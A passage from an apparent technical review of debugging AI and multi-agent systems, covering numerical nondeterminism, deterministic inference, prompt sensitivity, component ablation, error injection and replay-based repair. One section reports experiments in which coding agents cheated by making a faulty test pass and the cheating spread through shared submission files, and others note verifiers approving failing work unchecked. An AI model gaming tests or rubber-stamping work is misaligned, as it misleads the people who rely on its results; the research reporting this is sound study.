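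Rounding and server load can change a model's answer even at temperature 0, with the same model and exactly the same text.

### How a rounding error can redirect a run

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In the number format that most programming languages use by default, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually run in a much less precise format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact total is 0.

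A model scores each possible next token by adding up long series of products. It usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU may split a long sum into pieces, add each piece separately and combine the results. Splitting the sum differently has the same effect as moving the brackets in the example above.

Small numerical differences between runs usually don't change which token a model picks, because the most probable token is far enough ahead to stay there, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example with the words "know" and "have" at the same point in an answer. In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, on a different hardware setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, which changed the word the model produced at temperature 0.

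Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain why near ties are so sensitive. If there are only two possible tokens, the probability of the first depends on how far its score is ahead of the other's:

probability of the first token = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead))

If rounding increases a token's lead by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues checked this on four models and four types of GPU, running each prompt 50 times alongside other requests and recording the ten most probable tokens at each position. Over the 50 runs, the probability varied by less than 0.01% for about 90% of these tokens and by as much as 5% for about 1% of them. Most of the large variations were in probabilities between about 20% and 80%, and the pattern was much the same for every model and GPU. A developer can therefore use a trace that includes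 the probabilities to see where a run might have gone another way, without rerunning it.

Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing a different text in each, and the runs can diverge further. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0. The agent's task was to add a small feature to Django, a tool for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. The first run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the second "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed, searched only that file, and then inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and completed the task. The runs split before any tool had returned anything, so the difference must have come from the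 model's own computation.

### How much repeated runs differ

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

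Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Accuracy varied most for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a mathematics competition with 30 problems. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. In FP32, a format with about seven significant digits, the standard deviation was 0.

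That figure is unusually high, partly because one problem is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy in BF16 was only about 1 point. Yet the model's text differed between setups on more than 90% of those problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. A stable average is therefore not enough for a developer who wants to reproduce a particular failure, because the individual answer must be stable too.

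The studies disagree about the effect of batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. One experiment changed the hardware and the other changed the accompanying requests, so neither result is a safe general rule.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on agents, collecting 60,000 attempts at 500 real programming problems. They ran the full set of problems ten times for each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce this spread, but it delayed the first difference between runs. For one agent, the median position of the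 first differing token moved from 5 to 56.

They calculate that at typical levels of variation, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine full runs of the benchmark for each agent, and detecting one of 1 point takes 36.

### Making a model's output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of addition changes mainly because batch size changes. It quotes and disputes the explanation by Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the change to the timing of parallel calculations. If timing were the main cause, language models would have the same problem as the banking program that loses a deposit, whose result depends on timing. But the operations that normally produce a model's next token don't depend on which calculation finishes first. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two large grids of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, they got exactly the same result every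 time.

When a batch is large, a GPU gives each of its processing cores whole sums. When a batch is small, the GPU splits each sum among several cores so that fewer are idle, which can change how the result is rounded. Batch size depends on how heavily other people are using the server, so someone who asks the same question twice can get different answers.

An operation is *batch-invariant* if its result for one request is the same whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that lacked this property. One is attention, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text. Standard software splits a sum into a number of pieces that can depend on the server's load. The new version uses a fixed piece size instead, so a sum over 1,000 positions is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of the remaining 232.

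With the new operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without the new operations and 55 seconds with them. Improving the attention code reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the approach the same month (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In tests reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. The mode applies to the whole batch, so one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down all the others. The server produced a total of 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

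In Gond and colleagues' own method, LLM-42, the server generates text in the normal, fast way and then checks it. The server feeds each stretch of new tokens back through the model in a block of fixed size, so the GPU always adds the numbers in the same order. If the check gives a different token, the server keeps everything before it, uses the checked token and continues from there. Checking takes much less time than generating because the model can process existing text in parallel. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction. The server checks only requests for repeatable answers. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second.

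LLM-42's advantage is less clear when every request has to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found it still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads. But *CoRun* (2026), which proposes a rival method that pads batches to a fixed size, found LLM-42 slower than both batch-invariant operations and padding. For a developer investigating a few failures on a busy server, though, LLM-42's selective checking adds less overhead than these alternatives.

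There is a strong case that this part of the variation is an engineering defect, because engineers know its cause, can remove it, and can limit most of the overhead to the requests that need repeatability. Thinking Machines Lab criticises programmers who assume that a model is "probabilistic" anyway and loosen a failing test until it passes: "We reject this defeatism." If two runs ought to match exactly, any difference is evidence that something changed, and a fault in the server's code can't be mistaken for ordinary noise. The Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, takes a similar view of machine learning in general. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the institute considers the problem overstated and largely solvable by controlling random seeds and parallel execution.

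Even with the fix, Thinking Machines Lab notes, results can change with a different GPU or software version. Using FP32 reduces differences between machines, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. A developer who rents a model from a provider usually can't make any of these changes.

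### The case against forcing a single answer

Joshi and colleagues object that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that a developer who sees only one learns little about the rest. Suppose the writer in the archive system gives "1968" with a probability of 60% and "1931" with 40%. At temperature 0 it answers "1968" every time and passes every test. If the public version uses sampling, about two users in five get the wrong date. Rare failures are even easier to miss. A harmful reply with a probability of 2% will probably never appear at temperature 0, while 100 random samples would have an 87% chance of including it.

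Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. *Bitwise determinism* means that every run gives exactly the same output. *Distributional reproducibility* means that individual outputs may differ but their frequencies stay the same, so a system that fails 10% of the time this week will also fail 10% of the time next week. *Semantic stability* means that the wording may vary but the meaning does not. They think developers should normally aim for the second and third, but they accept that bitwise determinism is "indispensable" for debugging.

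One experiment tested 17 models on reworded questions from four standard language tests, comparing a single answer at temperature 0 with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. Across the four tests, Claude kept 79% to 82% of its original accuracy with the single answer and 85% to 91% with the vote. This is good evidence that ten samples are more informative than one, but weaker evidence against repeatability, because the ten samples could themselves be repeatable.

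SGLang's deterministic mode already lets developers repeat a sampled run exactly. Gond and colleagues describe how it uses a seed to generate the random numbers for sampling, with the Gumbel method from the previous section, so that the same input and seed always give the same token. A developer can run the archive system with 100 different seeds. If it gives "1931" with 40 of them, the developer can reproduce any of those failures exactly by reusing its seed. Much of Joshi and colleagues' argument is against temperature 0 rather than seeded sampling, because their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling.

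The evidence from agents partly supports them on that narrower point. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same harness. Lowering the temperature to make that agent easier to debug would also have made it much worse at solving problems. For another model, Devstral-2, the difference was within the noise.

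### What a repeatable failure is worth

Suppose a developer has made the archive system fully repeatable, and it now answers "1931" every time. The developer removes the passage about the old bridge, and the answer changes to "1968". By Zeller's standard, this proves that the passage was a cause of this failure. But if the two dates were nearly tied, removing an irrelevant passage or rewording the question might also have changed the answer. Repeatability doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees the same output only for identical text.

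*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) measured how small changes to a question affect an agent's reasoning and final answer. It used 1,530 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and about 11,150 variants, each meant to have the same answer as its original. Some variants paraphrased the question or replaced a few words with synonyms. Others reordered sentences, changed the layout or added an irrelevant sentence. Across ten models, rewording changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than the other edits did, after matching for size. The agents usually took the same first action, and their reasoning began to differ at the second step, so the start of a trace would look normal.

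Ordinary variation between runs affects both groups of variants, so it can't easily explain the gap. But most of the models were small, and the gap fell to 11 points when Zhang and Guo left out the Qwen family. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question by accident, because a very small model wrote them and another small model checked them.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent measurement that covers more capable models. It gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional work such as investment banking and one of tasks that require many software tools. It then altered one input at a time by removing information, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error, while keeping the task solvable. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the first benchmark and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the second. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6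 Sol lost about 5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41.

Many of these edits did more than change the wording, since an agent that follows an incorrect procedure has been misled. The irrelevant additions are a better test of sensitivity to things that shouldn't matter, and on the professional tasks they did more damage on average than missing or incorrect information. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference between the original and altered runs to the edit. That is safe for averages over many runs, but an individual agent might have failed on a second attempt even without the edit.

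Rewording a prompt can also make a behaviour appear or disappear. *Read and Ignore* (2026) examines agents that receive very open-ended instructions. In an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. One rewording lowered this to 0%, and another raised it to 100%. In a pilot of 80 runs, rewording reduced another behaviour, probing the boundaries of the environment, from about three turns per run to almost none in one model. A developer who had seen only one version of the prompt could have concluded that a behaviour was typical of the model or that it never happened.

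Some agents are less fragile. *From History to State* (2026) trained a small model for two simulated environments and then paraphrased its instructions. Its success rate fell from 76.8% to 72.2% in an online shop and from 89.6% to 89.1% in a household. (More individual tasks may have changed outcome than these averages show, since new successes offset new failures.) *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the type of task. If only a few sequences of actions are possible, an agent that slightly misreads its instructions will usually still take the same action. On open-ended research tasks, a slightly different reading of the question may lead the agent to search for something else entirely.

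This sensitivity affects how developers should test repairs, even on a fully repeatable system. The writer has no faulty line of code to correct, so a developer might add "watch for older bridges" to its prompt instead. If the answer then changes to "1968" on every run, the developer can't yet tell whether the instruction worked or whether the two dates were so nearly tied that almost any added sentence would have changed the answer. The developer can find out by collecting 20 wordings of the question that produce the wrong date, then trying the new instruction and an irrelevant sentence of similar length separately on each. If the instruction corrects 17 of them and the irrelevant sentence corrects 3, the instruction's content accounts for most of the corrections. If the irrelevant sentence corrects 15, the test mostly shows that the writer was already close to giving the right date.

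## Experiments that repair or combine components

A developer can reword the writer's prompt in minutes and then measure the result. Building a better retriever could take months, so it would help to know beforehand how much it would improve the final answers. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) estimated such gains by having people do part of the work. Workers corrected one component's output by hand, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and workers then judged the final result. Nushi and colleagues also explained why it is so hard to assign blame among several learned components, and the blender caption described earlier comes from their paper.

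### Correcting one component at a time

The system they studied writes captions for photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what it recognises in the image, each with a confidence score. A language model, much simpler than today's, turns these words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

Nushi and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 images and paid online workers to rate each caption from 1 to 5. They counted a caption as satisfactory if a majority of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. To simulate a better detector, workers added missing words to the detector's list and removed wrong ones. To simulate a better language model, they deleted captions that were clumsy or made no sense, without seeing the image. To simulate a better reranker, they chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions.

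| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to the original system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The paper's headline figures of 18%, 3% and 27% are the relative gains in the last column, which look larger than the gains in percentage points.

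The system's designers had wrongly expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. Correcting all three components and rating the results cost at most $1,850, far less than months of work on the wrong component would cost. But the figures are for nearly perfect corrections and don't show how hard each improvement would be to build. The reranker also had an advantage in this test, because workers chose the captions they thought fitted best, and workers then judged the results by much the same standard.

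### Entanglement and non-monotonic error

Nushi and colleagues use the blender caption as an example of entanglement, because each component's mistake mattered only in combination with what the others did. They suggest detecting entanglement by correcting components separately and then together. If two components are entangled, correcting either one alone may not help, even though correcting both helps a lot.

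The averages in the table show little sign of this. The three separate gains sum to 27.5 points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1. However, averages can hide entanglement. Images that need two corrections make the joint gain larger than the sum, while images that either correction alone would fix make it smaller, and these effects can cancel out.

A second complication is *non-monotonic error*, where improving a component makes the final result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector listed "teddy", "computer", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses". The system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the photograph contained no computer. The corrected list left out "computer" and gave every remaining word full confidence. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", but this person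 was not in the photograph. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a caption in which a person wore them.

The detector results may show the same problem. Correcting only the objects on the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well lowered it to 68.0%. Given a correct verb, the language model sometimes produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". A difference of about one point on 1,000 images could be due to chance, but such captions show how correcting the activities could make the results worse.

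Kästner and colleagues trace both complications to the lack of specifications. In their tax software, repairing the income module might expose an existing mistake in the deductions module, which a developer can identify by comparing that module's output with the tax rules. No such rules exist for the caption system's language model. It is acceptable for the model to add an object that the detector did not report, and often useful, because the detector misses things. Judged alone, the model was therefore behaving normally when it invented a person.

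They also suggest that the reranker may have learned to work around the other components' usual mistakes, for instance by ranking captions that mention people lower. This helps as long as the other components keep making those mistakes, but it may do harm once they improve.

Developers of newer systems still assume that this doesn't happen. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) presents a method for choosing a language model for each part of a system. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, the analysis assumes that a better model in one part never hurts the others, although the teddy-bear caption is a counterexample.

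*VERITAS* (2026), which describes a team of agents that tests medical hypotheses using scans, reports an apparent counterexample. Replacing the automatic outlines of structures in heart scans with correct ones lowered the accuracy of the team's evidence by 8.9 percentage points. Most of the hypotheses hardly depended on the outlines, and the paper suggests that the correct outlines came in a slightly different data format. If so, the cause is a fault in ordinary code that a programmer could find and correct.

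### Swapping the model behind one role

Modern agent systems make some component experiments much easier, because a developer can give a role to a different model by changing a setting. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a planner reads the requirements for a programming task, an executor writes the code and a verifier approves or rejects it. Kim and colleagues tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to these roles on 25 tasks. A team with a Google planner and Anthropic models in the other roles solved 26.7% of the tasks over three repetitions, compared with 22.7% for an all-Anthropic team that cost about twice as much.

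That gap is 20 successes against 17 in 75 runs. The ranking of the 27 teams also changed almost completely between repetitions, with rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28 (1 would mean the same order). The researchers therefore rely on averages for each role, such as a lead of about 3 points for the Anthropic model as executor. Because results vary this much between runs, even a direct comparison of whole systems can easily point to the wrong component.

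Removing a role can help or hurt, depending on the test. In a separate experiment with one model in all three roles and 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. But *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed *TeamBench* runs by six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the verifier lowered the share of fully solved tasks by 11 to 12 points. The models, tasks and measures of success differ, so both results can be right. The full team's advantage over a single agent also varied with task difficulty. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for the single agent, but 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three-fifths.

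Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared several ways of measuring an agent's importance: they removed the agent, replaced its model or improved its prompt, and measured how much the system's success rate changed. In a planning task based on Minecraft, some teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. Removing agents made the orchestrator look by far the most important, because the system could hardly run without it. Replacing models spread importance much more evenly, because every job was still filled.

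These differences matter for choosing a repair. When Lu and colleagues picked one agent whose prompt to improve, the average success rate was 44.2% if they chose by the effect of removing an agent and 48.0% if they chose by the measured effect of a better prompt. Developers should therefore rank components by the effect of the kind of change they intend to make. Asking a language model to predict the effect takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In the Minecraft task, its predictions about removing agents were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the real system failed.

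The ranking also depends on what the developer wants to improve. In a team of medical agents that Lu and colleagues examined, ranking the agents by how much their models contributed to correct diagnoses gave almost the reverse of the order for ethical answers. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

An experiment of this kind measures the effect of one change on one system. If a better writer raises the archive system's success rate from 80% to 90%, the developer has good evidence that the change is worth making. This doesn't show that the writer alone was at fault, because a better retriever might have achieved the same gain. Dividing the gain between the components with Shapley values doesn't identify the fault either, because the values depend on which change the researcher makes to each component.

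### Injecting errors into one agent

Researchers can also do the reverse and add an error to a working system. They then know exactly where the fault is and can see how far the error spreads.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this in six systems using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. In one version, software intercepted an agent's messages and put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. In another, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in systems where agents passed work along a chain, 10.5% where they all talked to one another, and 5.5% where one agent oversaw the others. There were only two systems of each kind, and they also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the arrangement.

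Non-monotonic error also occurred in the other direction, with some injected errors improving the result. In one programming task, an agent's code already contained a mistake, and the software added a more obvious one. A second agent noticed only the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both.

Such surprises don't make these systems unpredictable. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, and combined the measurements along the path that messages take. In the simplest case, this means multiplying. If a writer passes on 60% of an error in its input and a checker passes on half of what it receives, then 30% of the error reaches the user. The full method tracks four kinds of error and agents with several inputs:

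change in an agent's output ≈ the agent's response × change in its input

Yu and colleagues fitted these responses on one set of questions and predicted the results on another. Across three Qwen models and six team arrangements, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of about 0.84. A simpler method, which predicted the final effect directly from the initial error, averaged 0.47. Their method was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly below the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26.

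They also disabled one agent and tried to identify it. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. Subtracting the part of each change that came from earlier agents raised this to 77%. In a related test, repairing the agent that the method selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. This is direct evidence that developers can sometimes trace a failure to its source even when errors pass through several learned components. The conditions were favourable, though, since the faults were artificial, the paths were known in advance, and an undamaged version was available for comparison.

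### Failures that tests of single agents miss

A developer can't predict how a whole system will behave from tests of its parts if the parts behave differently together. Vaid (2026) demonstrated this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

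Seven percent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other models reacted to different degrees. When they could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of runs, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Developers can therefore test a model for this weakness, but only if the test shows it other agents' graded work.

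When almost every agent in a team cheats, it would be hard to blame one of them, but the experiments show several things that a developer could change. These include the faulty test, which is an ordinary mistake in a file, and a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. The presence of teammates did not cause this early cheating, which Vaid traced to the sentence about visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while agents in teams without it cheated in only 4 of 68.

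Labeling a cheat differently also changed the rate of cheating, which fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. These comparisons are an example of successful debugging. They required many runs of the whole system, with one thing changed at a time, and examining a single agent would not have replaced them.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often cheating starts to spread this way in real use is unknown.

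### Typed interfaces and checks between components

In ordinary software, programmers limit how components can affect one another. One method is a *typed interface*, a rule about the form of the data passed between components. For example, the harness could require the archive system's writer to return a four-digit year.

Such rules can prevent some failures completely. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that often tried to call the function it was supposed to write when it should have called the tool for running tests. Enforcing a strict format for tool calls reduced these mistakes from 22 in 100 problems to none, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026), a small pilot study with one model, stricter formats reduced formatting errors, but the agent still completed none of its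 tasks.

A format rule can't detect a wrong answer in the right format, so the four-digit rule would accept both "1931" and "1968". Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, examined this limitation by damaging messages between agents in an experiment with more than 29,000 runs. When they removed part of a message's content but left it readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. When they removed the whole message at the same point, every failure gave an immediate warning. A rule listing the required contents would catch many incomplete messages, but not a false statement in a complete one.

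Zhou and colleagues also gave some teams a second path that sent a worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. These teams succeeded in 53.0% of damaged runs, compared with about 3% for teams without it. The injected errors did not affect the second path, so the comparison shows how much an undamaged copy helps. A second copy of the passage about the old bridge would not have helped the archive system.

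Checks on content give mixed results. Huang and colleagues added an agent that inspected and corrected every message, and told the other agents to challenge what they received. In one programming system, a faulty agent had reduced the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and these measures raised it to 75.0%. But when the verifiers in *TeamBench* gave a verdict on work that should have failed, they approved it 49.4% of the time. Some never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was finished.

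Even an accurate check may not stop an error from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a reviewed cheat later cheated too. The reviewer only labeled the cheats, and the rejected code stayed in the shared file. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' inspector replaced a faulty message before any other agent received it. A check reduces entanglement more reliably if it stops bad output from reaching the next component, although Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

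Another option is to restrict what each agent can do. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams whose roles the operating system enforced. Enforcement reduced verifiers' attempts to edit the executor's code from 256 to 72. The success rate hardly changed, but the traces became easier to interpret. Without enforcement, a developer tracing a bad line of code can't assume that the executor wrote it.

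## Experiments that replay a failed run with one change

Researchers who inject an error know where it is and can compare the faulty system with the undamaged one. A developer with a real failure has only the trace, and running the task again may produce a run that differs from the failed one in many ways. Replay avoids this by keeping everything before the changed step the same.

### How record and replay works

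*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a replay system that works with existing multi-agent software. While the agents carry out a task, SymTrace intercepts every request to a language model or a tool, passes it on as usual, then saves it with the reply and its position in the order of events. It also saves the task, the starting state and the settings.

SymTrace replays the run by restarting the same system from the beginning. Until the system reaches the step that the developer wants to change, SymTrace checks that each request matches the saved one, then returns the saved reply without contacting the model or tool. The system's own code processes each reply as it did before, which leads it to make the same next request. If a request doesn't match, the new run has departed from the old one, so SymTrace stops and reports the difference. At the chosen step,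 SymTrace adds the developer's guidance to the request and sends it to the live model. All later requests also go to live models and tools.

In the archive system, a developer who suspects the writer would replay the search so that the writer receives the same three passages. SymTrace would then add "watch for older bridges" to the writer's prompt, and the writer and checker would produce new outputs.

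Replaying the saved replies up to the chosen step works only if the code, settings and starting state are the same, the system's own code responds to the same replies in the same way, and the recording includes every outside input, such as the time of day.

A replay also needs the outside world to be in the right state. Suppose an agent created a customer account at step 5, and the developer wants to change step 9. The replay returns the saved message that the account exists. If the developer has reset the database, the account is gone and a live step that looks for it will fail. If the developer hasn't reset it, the database may also contain all the changes the agent made after step 9. The developer needs a copy of the database as it was just before step 9, or a test environment in which the agent can safely create the account again. Luan and colleagues did not exclude failures with this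 problem from their experiments.

Saved replies are less useful after the change, because the agent may ask for something it never asked for in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends deciding beforehand how to handle requests with no saved reply, and resetting any simulated environment between attempts. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a recorder for agent runs but does not promise to repeat a remote model's replies exactly, because providers change their models.

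### How often replay reproduces a failure

Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to systems built with three multi-agent frameworks: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. All the systems used the model deepseek-v4-flash at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. In each failed run, people marked the earliest step that someone could have corrected.

The researchers reran each failed task three times from the beginning and replayed each failed run three times up to the marked step. A language model judged that the same failure occurred in 67.97% of the complete reruns and 80.78% of the replays. The failure occurred on all three attempts in 41.42% of cases with complete reruns and 52.43% with replays.

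Replay fell well short of 100% because the marked step and everything after it ran live. In one case, three replays with identical histories produced three different answers, none supported by evidence. In another, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it during the replay.

In 71% of cases, there was also little to replay, because only two or three recorded events came before the marked step. Replay improved on a complete rerun by 9.8 percentage points in those cases, by 17.8 points with four to eight earlier events, and by 25.7 points with nine or more. Replay therefore seems most useful for long runs, which are also the hardest to understand by reading the trace.

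### Separating a repair from a lucky second attempt

Luan and colleagues next compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures. Their own method, SymTrace, uses fixed rules to check each step for four symptoms: breaking a stated requirement, repeating earlier work without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and making a claim that the agent's actions don't support. A language model then confirms or rejects each symptom. SymTrace replays the run up to the first step that looks suspicious enough and asks the agent to reconsider, giving it the symptoms and the evidence for them but not the correct answer.

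| What the researchers did | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the last step, with a general instruction to re-check it | 1 | 1.31% |
| Changed a random step, with the same general instruction | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restarted the task, with general criticism of the earlier answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restarted the task and asked the agents to reflect on the earlier answer | 3 | 4.29% |
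| Restarted the task without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Changed a suspicious step, with guidance about its symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

General criticism and reflection did no better than trying again, which suggests that the successes after a restart were mostly luck. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. None of the runs found the weather records, but an unguided restart still gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns. Successful runs also often failed by chance when repeated. The researchers reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed.

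The 20.15% is much higher than the other figures, but the experiment can't show whether the guidance repaired the runs or the model just got lucky on a second attempt. Luan and colleagues didn't replay each run to the same suspicious step and let the model try again without guidance. Their random-step and last-step controls use different steps and a different instruction. The 20.15% therefore combines the effects of choosing a good step, giving specific guidance and getting a second attempt at that step. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the choice of step from the guidance.

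Their reproduction experiment allows a rough estimate of the missing figure, the share of failures that unguided replay would repair. Unguided replays to the step that people had marked ended differently from the original failure 19.22% of the time, counting both successes and new failures. Complete reruns ended differently 32.03% of the time, but only 6.90% of the tasks succeeded even with three attempts. If successes made up a similarly small part of the changed outcomes in replays, unguided replay would repair about 4% of failures at most. This suggests that luck explains only a small part of the 20.15%, although the suspicious steps were not always the ones that people had marked.

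The comparison with unguided restarts also has a problem, because the paper lists too few model calls for them. Unguided restarts never repaired 499 of the failures, so at three attempts each, those failures alone should account for 1,497 attempts. Every attempt needs at least one model call, but the paper lists only 1,021 calls for all the unguided restarts together. Either the log is incomplete or some attempts ended before they properly began, in which case the 6.90% repair rate for unguided restarts is too low.

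Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which a program can restore every order, refund and email exactly as it was before a given step. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from the replacement five times. It also continues five times from its own original action at the same step, which is the control that was missing. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the change.

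Over 62 failed runs, the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). The other twelve models raised it by 32.3 to 48.4 points, and the differences between models could be due to chance. These results are strong evidence that changing one step can help the agent much more than another attempt alone.

The experiment also shows why the control has to restart at the same step as the changed run. When the researchers restarted runs without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded from a random step, but only 3.5% succeeded from the first irreversible action, such as paying a refund. This is probably because an early restart gives the agent another chance at every later decision. Shah corrects for this effect when choosing the responsible step.

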